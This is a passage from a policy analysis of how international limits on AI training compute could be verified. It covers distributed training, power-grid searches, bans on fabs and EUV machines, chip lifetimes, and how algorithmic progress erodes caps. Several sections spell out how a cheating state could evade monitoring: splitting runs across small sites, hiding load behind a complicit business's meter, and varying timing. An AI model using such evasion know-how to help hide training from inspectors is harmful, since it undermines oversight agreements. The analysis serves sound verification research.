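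Rahman's paper, published a month later, is more cautious about governments. It rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states, and it rates chip registries and short-notice inspections as medium at best against states. Twelve sites with 2,048 chips each would need hardly more staff than one large data center. A cheating government would need thousands of sites only if the other side could enforce a rule that covered very small clusters, and such a rule can't be enforced with satellites.

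The links between sites would reveal little. Rahman calculates that a run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs less than 40 megabits a second per group, which is below the average speed of an American home connection. Operators could also vary the timing. Kryś and colleagues note that the groups training a model called INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes and could have waited longer. An observer would need data from internet providers just to look for a pattern, and Rahman rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective against both companies and states.

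Restrictions on equipment could make cheating more expensive. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model without exceeding the treaty's limit. Rahman proposed counting memory as well, and MIRI has added this to its draft. A cheater would then need about five times as many groups to train an equally good model, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more. But nobody can tell from outside a building how much memory the chips inside it have.

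### Searching the power grid

Inspectors with electricity data could also search for the groups of chips in a split run. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households. About 16 kilowatts go to the servers and the rest to cooling. A group with its own meter would be easy to identify because its load is so steady. It might also be detectable at a substation. At night, when other loads are steady, switching on 26 kilowatts produces a jump seven or eight times the normal fluctuation at a substation meter carrying about a megawatt.

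A careful operator would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business, whose owner would have to be complicit. Parshall assumes that the extra load would be noticeable unless the business used at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would need about 130 groups. That is far fewer than Rahman's 4,706, mainly because Parshall assumes connections of 1 gigabit a second and no limit on memory. With the memory limit, the number rises to 298.

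Inspectors could then visit possible hosts at random:

- chance that one visit finds nothing = 1 − 131 ÷ 235,000 = 99.94%
- chance that 5,300 visits find nothing = about 5%

Inspectors would need to make about 2,650 inspections a year for two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one group. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer groups. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year. These figures also assume that inspectors never overlook a group at a site they visit. If they missed half, they would need roughly twice as many visits.

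Grid monitoring requires much more than remote observation. It needs utility data that the inspectors can trust and the right to enter any of those 235,000 sites. That might be realistic for a government looking for an illegal training run in its own country, but much less so for a foreign government. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid, although a small diesel generator can produce 26 kilowatts. Even a country with honest utilities would have to admit foreign inspectors about 2,650 times a year, whereas New START allowed 18.

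## Limits on chip factories and lithography machines

A developer who spreads a training run over many small sites still needs chips, and very few factories can make them. Governments could therefore limit AI hardware at the factory instead of the data center. A chip factory, or fab, is much harder to hide than a data center. But a limit on fabs would take years to reduce the amount of computing in use, because chips already sold would keep working.

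### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip starts in two kinds of factory, or fab. A logic fab prints the processor on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A memory fab makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can supply data as fast as the processor needs it. An advanced packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. The most advanced logic fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

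Koopmanschap and Barten name the firms that dominate each step. Sites are harder to count than firms, so the last column is approximate.

| Step | Firms | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC makes almost all advanced chips | Fewer than 20 fabs make AI chips, mostly in Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A handful, mostly in East Asia |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale | A handful, mostly in Taiwan |
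| EUV machines | ASML | Final assembly in Veldhoven, the Netherlands |

The number of sites depends partly on what counts as one. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has two fabs connected by a bridge, with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, consider them effectively one fab. The US government treated them as two under its export rules and had only one on its restricted list.

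China is building its own AI chip supply chain. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts China's logic chip production three to five years behind TSMC's, and its leading memory company, CXMT, three to four years behind the global leaders. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than of processors, to limit how many AI chips Huawei could make.

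### What a fab looks like from above

A leading fab is one of the largest industrial buildings in the world, and it takes years to build. TSMC started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Fabs in Taiwan take less time to build, but an observer would still have much more time to notice one than to notice a data center like Colossus 2.

The equipment around the building is also distinctive:

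- Power. A leading fab can need 100 megawatts or more, so it has a large substation.
- Water. Workers rinse wafers many times in extremely pure water, which requires a treatment plant and storage tanks.
- Gas. Fabs use a great deal of nitrogen. A plant next door often separates it from air in a tall insulated tower.
- Exhaust. Wide ducts lead to rows of scrubbers, which remove acids and solvents from the air before it leaves the stacks.

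An analyst could at first mistake a fab for a data center, because both have cooling towers and backup generators. The fab's nitrogen tower and scrubbers should distinguish it, since data centers need neither.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a covert fab for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Their argument is convincing for a fab built in secret, but less so for a known fab whose owner claims to make chips for household appliances.

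An analyst can't check from above which generation of chip a factory makes, because the outside of the building does not reveal it. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights found evidence of progress at the chipmaker SMIC by taking apart a phone. In December 2025 TechInsights examined the processor in a new Huawei phone and concluded that SMIC had improved its manufacturing process. This method would not work for chips used only in a secret data center, because TechInsights could not buy them.

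The yield, or share of chips that work, is even harder to learn. A fab with a yield of 20% looks the same as one with 80% but makes a quarter as many usable chips. Patel and colleagues could report only rumors that SMIC's yields on large chips were poor. Nor could an analyst tell AI chips from other advanced chips, since SMIC made both a Huawei phone processor and the Ascend 910B AI chip with its 7-nanometer process. (The number is a label for a generation of chips, with smaller numbers for newer generations.)

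Some finished fabs make nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* describes many empty shells in China left by projects that ran out of money or never mastered the technology. Its count of 44 Chinese wafer plants in early 2024 included seven inactive ones.

### The factories in Guanlan

The Financial Times used satellite images to investigate three chip factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*, the images showed that construction started in 2022 and moved quickly, and that the three factories shared a distinctive style.

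The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and on visits nearby for its claim that Huawei was the key player behind all three sites, and for its details of who ran each one. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* relays the report that Huawei itself operates one plant, for phone processors and AI chips, and that partners presumably operate the two beside it.

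That identification may be wrong. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, cites sources who say that the plant the Financial Times attributed to Huawei probably belonged to SWX, a company that focuses on memory. If they are right, reporters with satellite images, informants and access to the street outside mistook a memory fab for a processor fab. The dispute is over who owned the plant and what it was for, while the images could establish only that the building exists, how big it is and when it went up.

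Patel and colleagues use overhead images to show that Pengjin, which could still import most Western equipment, was building a fab across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that could not. They suspect that the two companies would share equipment. The images can show that the buildings are neighbors, but the suspicion depends on corporate records and on Huawei's links to both companies.

### A ban on new leading-edge fabs

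Observers could verify a ban on new fabs more easily than any limit on data centers, if the ban covered every large fab. A ban on "leading-edge" fabs alone would fail, because the owner could call a new leading-edge fab "mature". Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies doing this to get around export controls. They also note that a company can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab.

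Empty shells would be a loophole, as large empty warehouses would be under a freeze on data centers. A country could equip a building that was already standing when the agreement was signed, and most of the work would happen indoors. New scrubbers and gas tanks outside would give some warning, but a shell designed for a fab might already have them.

The larger weakness of a ban on new fabs is that existing fabs would keep producing. TSMC could also make more AI chips in the fabs it has by making fewer phone processors. The ban would therefore slow the growth of AI computing only after existing fabs could no longer increase their output of AI chips, and perhaps not even then, since each generation of chips does more computing per wafer.

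### Closing named fabs

Closing a fab would have a faster effect, and satellites could verify a complete closure fairly well. The cooling towers would stop giving off vapor, the stacks would go cold, and the car parks would empty. A partial closure is harder to verify. An owner who hoped to reopen would want to keep the air in the cleanrooms filtered and at a steady temperature, so some of the cooling would stay on. An observer could easily confuse a fab on standby with one running a few production lines.

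Negotiators could require owners to dismantle the outdoor equipment that a fab can't work without, such as the exhaust scrubbers and the nitrogen plant. An observer could then check that this equipment is still missing instead of judging how busy the building is. Replacing the equipment would probably take months and would be visible.

A treaty that listed companies by name would invite the same evasion as American export controls. Patel and colleagues compare those controls to whack-a-mole, because a company can set up a new entity next door faster than regulators can list it. They conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. A treaty could similarly close every fab within a marked area, whoever owns it.

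Most of the world's advanced logic fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A closure agreement between the United States and China would achieve little without Taiwan, and China does not accept that Taiwan's government can sign treaties. South Korea would also have to agree if the agreement covered HBM fabs.

### A ban on EUV machines

EUV lithography machines look ideal to limit because only one company, ASML, sells them. They cost about $250 million each, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers for their parts, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A ban could stop ASML from selling more machines or require owners to switch off the ones they have.

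Satellites are nearly useless for counting lithography machines. ASML's most advanced machine is about as big as a school bus and stands inside a fab with hundreds of other machines. It arrives in pieces, in crates that could hold any factory equipment. A photograph of the roof would look the same whether the fab had two lithography machines or twenty, and whether or not they were running.

A small counting error could matter a great deal. The assumptions in this rough calculation are that a machine prints 100 wafers an hour, runs half the time, and has to expose each wafer 20 times, and that a wafer yields 30 working chips the size of an H100:

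- 100 × 8,760 hours × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 21,900 finished wafers a year
- 21,900 × 30 = about 660,000 chips a year

One uncounted lithography machine, in a fab with all the other equipment it needed, could make enough chips each year for almost half the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Export records would be much better than satellites for tracking lithography machines. ASML knows where it has delivered every machine, and it told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Such records are not remote observation, but in most cases they would not come from the observed state either. The Netherlands, for example, could report what ASML had shipped to Taiwan or the United States without the buyer's cooperation. This kind of data can be detailed. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used toolmakers' figures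 to establish that non-American firms' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell slightly in early 2025.

Service records could help with the harder question of whether a machine still works, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts. Patel and colleagues estimated that China's existing fabs would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months of a cutoff in sales and service. A bill before Congress in 2026, the MATCH Act, would ban the servicing of older lithography machines at several Chinese companies. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Chinese fabs have prepared by using outside engineers and gray-market parts to keep their ASML machines running, so they may last longer than six months.

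Parts records have gaps too. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that China's most advanced homemade lithography machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Both claims could be true if the lenses came from old ASML machines, but in that case Zeiss's sales records would not have revealed their use in the Chinese machine.

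A ban on EUV would also not stop China from making the AI chips it makes now. SMIC uses an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which sends light through a thin layer of water. SMIC can reach 7 nanometers with it by printing each layer in several passes. An EUV ban would therefore stop TSMC's most advanced production lines while SMIC's kept running. Washington would be unlikely to accept that unless the ban also covered immersion machines, which many fabs use to make ordinary chips. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines a year worldwide.

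### China's own EUV machine

Export records will stop being enough if China builds its own EUV machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, finished China's main prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype is many times larger than ASML's machines and fills nearly an entire factory floor.

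The prototype existed for most of a year before Reuters revealed it, using information from people who knew about the project. Satellite photos of the building, even taken every day, might not have shown what was inside. Tsinghua University is working on a different light source that needs a particle accelerator, a ring 100 to 150 meters around. Even that ring would be only 32 to 48 meters across, so it could fit under an ordinary factory roof.

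China was still some way from a usable machine in late 2026. As of August, the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed any wafers. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography. The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A group in Harbin had reached around 100 watts. If chip output rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would make 2.5% as many chips as ASML's, or about 16,000 a year by the calculation above.

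Forecasts of when this will change differ by more than a decade, partly because they predict different milestones. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Langdao Silex promises a commercial light source in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them suspects that the announcements are meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

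AI Futures Project asks when Chinese EUV machines will make 5-nanometer chips on a large commercial scale, and bases its answer on how long ASML took:

- The Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometer chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, which for China would mean 2037 to 2039.
- The industry as a whole took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020. If serious Chinese work began between 2015 and 2021, the same interval would end between 2038 and 2044.

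These dates are probably too late, because they assume China will repeat ASML's path at ASML's speed. China knows which approach worked, has hired people who built the original, and can use AI systems that ASML never had. AI Futures Project lists all of these as reasons for an earlier date, along with reasons for a later one, such as weak suppliers. A government willing to pay any price for AI chips would also not need commercial yields. An agreement signed in 2027 could perhaps rely on ASML's records for a few years, but it should not count on them through the 2030s.

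China's DUV program is closer to producing usable machines. Tom's Hardware reports plans for about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but they still depend on Japanese components, and Chinese fabs have yet to prove them in production.

### How long existing chips last

If every fab stopped making AI chips tomorrow, data centers would keep growing for perhaps half a year, unless the agreement also froze unfinished goods. Wafers spend about three months in an advanced fab, and the chips then have to be packaged, tested and installed. Once growth stopped, computing capacity would decline only as chips broke.

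There is little public evidence on how quickly that happens. The 419 unexpected stops in Meta's Llama 3 run give a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate, if each stop meant that one chip was lost for good:

- 419 ÷ (16,384 chips × 54/365 of a year) = 0.17 failures per chip per year
- share of chips lost each year = 1 − e^(−0.17) = about 16%

The true rate must be lower, because software errors and bad cables also stop training runs, and technicians can repair some faulty hardware. The table also includes a purely illustrative loss of 5% a year and the common rule of thumb that a chip lasts about five years. In the last column, capacity doubles every year before the halt, so more than half of it is under a year old when production stops.

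| Years after the halt | 5% lost each year | 16% lost each year | Every chip lasts exactly five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 84% | 97% |
| 2 | 90% | 71% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 59% | 77% |
| 4 | 81% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 77% | 42% | 0% |

At least three-quarters of the capacity would survive for three years in two of the three cases. The last column drops to zero because of the assumption that all chips fail at exactly five years, whereas real chips would fail at different times. The rule of thumb may also reflect when owners want to replace chips with better ones, and after a halt there would be no better ones to buy. Owners could run chips at lower power to make them last longer, and use parts from broken servers to repair others.

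The remaining capacity would be very large. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, using Epoch AI's data. After five years of losing 16% annually, about 8.4 million would be left. If each matched an H100, together they would have more than five times the capacity of Colossus 2. One developer using them all at a third of their peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten hours with 16-bit numbers, or about five hours with the faster 8-bit format.

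A halt in production would therefore do much more to prevent growth than to reduce existing capacity. If capacity would otherwise have doubled every year, it would have been eight times as large after three years, so a halt would make a big difference by then even if it removed no chips. But it could not stop a training run planned for next month.

### Phones, cars and armies

The obvious objection to closing fabs is that the world also needs them for chips unrelated to AI. TSMC, which had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, makes processors for phones and laptops as well as for AI. Closing its most advanced fabs would hurt companies and customers that have nothing to do with training large models.

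The objection is weakest for cars, because most of their chips are of older generations and a limit on the most advanced fabs would leave most car production alone. Phone makers could go back to older processors, which would be unpopular but not disastrous. Both points hold only if the limit exempts older fabs, and an observer can't tell from above whether an older fab has started making 7-nanometer AI chips.

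A more selective limit could target high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Leading AI chips depend on both, while ordinary phones and cars use neither HBM nor the kind of packaging that connects it to a processor. But HBM is made from chips produced in fabs that also make ordinary memory, and an observer could not check which kind a fab was making. Closing whole packaging plants would be easier to verify, unless companies moved the equipment to another building, which would be hard to find because packaging plants are less distinctive than fabs.

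Military demand is a bigger obstacle. Weapons stay in service for decades and mostly use older chips, which governments could stockpile before a closure. But Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei's fab network is also meant to supply the Chinese military, and American forces want advanced chips for many of the same purposes. Neither government is likely to close its own fabs just because the other side's look closed in satellite images.

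Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production only at fabs whose chips can't be tracked. Other fabs could keep making chips for phones, cars and armies while monitors followed each AI chip from the production line to a supervised data center. This is the best answer to the objection, but it would require monitoring inside the factories.

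## How fast a fixed cap stops limiting capability

Even if every chip factory closed, better algorithms would let developers keep getting more capability from the chips they already had. A fixed cap on a site's power would loosen faster than a cap on chips, because owners could also install more efficient chips. Similarly, after the number of missile silos was frozen in 1972, the number of warheads in them kept growing. But a missile can lift only so many warheads, and nobody has found a comparable limit on algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. The rates at which algorithms and chips improve can be used to estimate how many years a cap would last.

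### The erosion formula

Suppose a developer wants to train a model of some fixed capability, in a run of fixed length. Let *a* be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and *h* the factor by which chip performance per watt grows. If the run needs C₀ operations and a site of power P₀ today, then after *t* years:

- training compute needed = C₀ ÷ aᵗ
- computation per megawatt = today's figure × hᵗ
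- site power needed = P₀ ÷ (a × h)ᵗ

The time until a smaller site of power P₁ is enough follows from the last line:

- t = ln(P₀ ÷ P₁) ÷ ln(a × h)

The most useful case is a 100-fold reduction, from 1 gigawatt to 10 megawatts, and ln(100) is 4.61. A 1-gigawatt cap would affect only the very largest sites, and 10 megawatts is a rough guess at the smallest ordinary site that a satellite search would find.

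| Growth rates | a | h | a × h | Years from 1 GW to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate of efficiency | 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Newer estimate of efficiency | 6 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Strict treaty | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 9.9 |

The last row uses the rates Rahman assumed in the study of distributed training, after corresponding with the drafters of MIRI's treaty. The hardware rate is for operations per dollar, so it is only a stand-in for performance per watt. The treaty is meant to stop research on algorithms and hardware completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. An agreement without inspectors could not enforce a ban on research, so it would be unlikely to last the ten years in that row.

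Two generations of Nvidia chips provide a check on *h*. The chips used at Colossus 2 deliver about 1.75 times as much computing per megawatt as H100s. Nvidia announced the two generations two years apart, so the yearly factor is √1.75, or 1.32. Parshall's figures for rated server power, 1.28 kilowatts per H100 and 0.66 per H100-equivalent for the newer chips, imply a factor of 1.39 a year. Using 1.32 instead of 1.4 changes the first two results by less than two months. One pair of chips is weak evidence for a trend, but *h* would have to be very different to change the results much, because *a* is so much larger.

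### What a 10-megawatt site can train today

The formula gives the rate at which the required site shrinks, but not its current size. The table below shows how long sites of different sizes take to perform 10²⁶ operations if their chips use 8-bit numbers and reach 40% of peak speed. Power means facility power, at 1.4 times IT power.

| Facility power | With H100s | With the chips used at Colossus 2 |
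|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 3 days | 1.7 days |
| 100 MW | 30 days | 17 days |
| 10 MW | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1 MW | 8 years | 5 years |

Training with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take a tenth of the time, so a 10-megawatt site could finish one in 17 to 30 days.

By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, so those totals are no longer small for a leading model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that some of the models used far less and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss quite capable systems, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for California's AI law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers,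 because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, and pointed out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then would cut that to about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but the danger does depend on how much compute the most capable models need, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

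The next table combines these figures with the erosion formula to show how long it will be until 10 megawatts is enough, assuming a 90-day run on the chips used at Colossus 2.

| Training compute | Site needed today | Years to 10 MW if a = 3 | If a = 6 | Under a strict treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 MW | Already smaller | Already smaller | Already smaller |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 MW | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
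| 10²⁷ FLOP | 193 MW | 2.1 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 GW | 3.2 | 2.2 | 9.9 |

So the two or three years of delay that a 1-gigawatt cap seems to provide apply only to models that need a whole gigawatt for three months. Such a run performs about fifty times the 10²⁶ operations that most Claude models stayed under. Today, a 19-megawatt site could perform 10²⁶ operations in the same three months. A cheating government could also wait longer, since a 10-megawatt site would perform more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations in two years.

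The table assumes that whoever runs the hidden site knows the best current methods. A government whose developers lag behind Anthropic would need more operations for the same result, at least until the methods spread through publications, new employees or theft.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, groups the estimates under two methods. In the first, researchers pick a level of capability and track how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it falls. In the second, they fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. Both methods lack data, because companies seldom disclose training compute and benchmarks become too easy to tell new models apart within a few years.

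| Source | Central estimate of a | Range | Years from 1 GW to 10 MW, with h = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 3.2 (1.0 to 6.2) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.5) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.7 (1.1 to 4.5) |
| MIRI, best guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.4 (0.8 to 4.5) |

The first row is mostly of historical interest. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from 2024, covers only the pretraining stage of models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doubled the central figure in December 2025, and two alternative methods in the same paper gave 10 and 20. The Epoch AI guess of 10 is meant to include reinforcement learning and other later training, for which public data are very poor. It is one author's judgment, and the author says it might change from day to day.

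MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures and makes the most useful distinction for a cap, between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that no model has reached yet. The erosion formula requires the catch-up rate, which MIRI measured at 16× or 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged results across capability levels.

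Catch-up may be faster because developers can use an existing model to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps developers match a larger model, but it doesn't help anyone go beyond the largest one. The compute needed for capabilities that exist when an agreement is signed should therefore fall quickly, while capabilities that the cap prevented anyone from reaching would have no existing model to distill from.

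The MIRI figures are fragile. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives yearly rates from about 2× to about 30,000× for individual levels of capability, and a commenter called such a spread a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also noted that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that newer models often do more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Yet when asked for a forecast, the commenter predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall by a factor of about 13 within a year, so the commenter and the author disagreed much more about the method than about the likely result.

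Reinforcement learning makes the measurement harder. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. An estimate of *a* based only on the loss would have shown almost no progress between them.

### Whether the gains survive at small scale

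The formula assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then took a small modern language model and removed its improvements, first one at a time and then together. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

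Gundlach and colleagues next compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM design at increasing sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to about 10²³ operations, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. Two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

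If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from running a few good ideas on more and more chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this view. It reports that three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, while improvements that depend on compute can give 10 to 50-fold or more, but only to developers with enough chips. A power cap would then slow efficiency gains, so the site needed for a given capability would shrink more slowly than the formula predicts.

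The evidence is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so their conclusion about 10²³ extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. They ran no experiments on data improvements and left out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain with better data than with ideas that only work at large scale.

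Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is probably small if companies compare their algorithms every year or so. In an invented example, a company trains with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, and measures an efficiency gain of 3.3. Testing the new algorithms at the old scale would have shown a gain of 2.5. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 in the erosion formula would lengthen the erosion time from 3.0 years to 3.7.

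The catch-up estimates should need less correction. They are based on the compute that smaller, newer models used, so they already include any loss from working at a smaller scale. But those models came out while the largest training runs were still growing, and their developers could learn from experiments and distill from models that a cap would have prohibited.

### Why falling prices measure something else

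Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure describes the cost of using a model, so it can't be used as the value of *a*, which describes the compute needed to train one.

Training compute and the price of an answer can move in opposite directions. Training a small model for longer, for example, raises compute but lowers the price. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when software serves more users per chip, or when companies accept smaller profits. Since hardware improvements are already part of the 13-fold figure, multiplying it by *h* would count them twice.

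The price does affect how many copies of a model a small site could run once it had the model.

### What a cap still holds back

Defenders of caps can accept all of this and still argue that a fixed capability is the wrong test. A cap also restricts the frontier. The seven-month doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* means that the record for computing capacity at one site grows about 3.3-fold a year. Under a power cap, the capacity of the largest permitted site would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold. Multiplying by *a* gives the growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. With a = 6 and runs that grow in step with the largest sites:

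- no cap: 3.3 × 6 = about 20-fold a year
- fixed power cap: 1.4 × 6 = 8.4-fold a year
- gap after three years = (3.3 ÷ 1.4)³ = about 13-fold

Three years under the cap would delay the frontier by only about ten months, because an uncapped frontier growing 20-fold a year would cover the 13-fold gap in that time. If the cap also slowed algorithmic progress from 6-fold to 3-fold a year, the delay would be about 19 months. Either delay would be shorter if developers joined several sites into one run, which a per-site cap allows.

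Caps could slow algorithmic progress because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

- pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth would reduce its pace to about 35% of the original. Multiplying the logarithm of *a* by 0.35 lowers *a* from 6 to 1.9, and the erosion time from 1 gigawatt to 10 megawatts rises from 2.2 years to 4.7. Tadepalli concludes that the model favors rules that restrict research compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a compatible conclusion, that it is unlikely anyone could hold back algorithms effectively without limiting compute.

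The limits a satellite can check don't restrict research specifically. Under a cap on each site, a developer could still run its experiments across many smaller sites. A construction freeze would slow the growth of total computing capacity, but developers could still move chips from other work to research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, so they could have expanded a good deal even if nobody had built anything new. Developers could expand reinforcement learning in the same ways, because it spreads easily across sites even though it uses a lot of compute.

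A cap also limits how many copies of a model can work at once, and this limit is probably more robust than people expect from the training figures alone. As a rough estimate, a 10-megawatt site with the chips used at Colossus 2 could run about 37,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, while a 1-gigawatt site could run 3.7 million. This assumes that the model uses 450 billion parameters for each token, which is Nesov's guess for one line of Claude models, and that the chips reach 10% of their peak speed when running it. The difference would matter greatly to a government that wanted to automate much of its economy or research. But 37,000 copies of a strong model would be more than enough for many kinds of misuse, including most cyberattacks, and smaller models would allow more copies every year.

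### AI systems that do the research

All the rates so far describe research done mainly by people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

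The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of efficiency gains doubled as well, *a* would be squared:

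- a = 3 becomes 9, and the erosion time falls from 3.2 years to 1.8
- a = 6 becomes 36, and the erosion time falls from 2.2 years to 1.2

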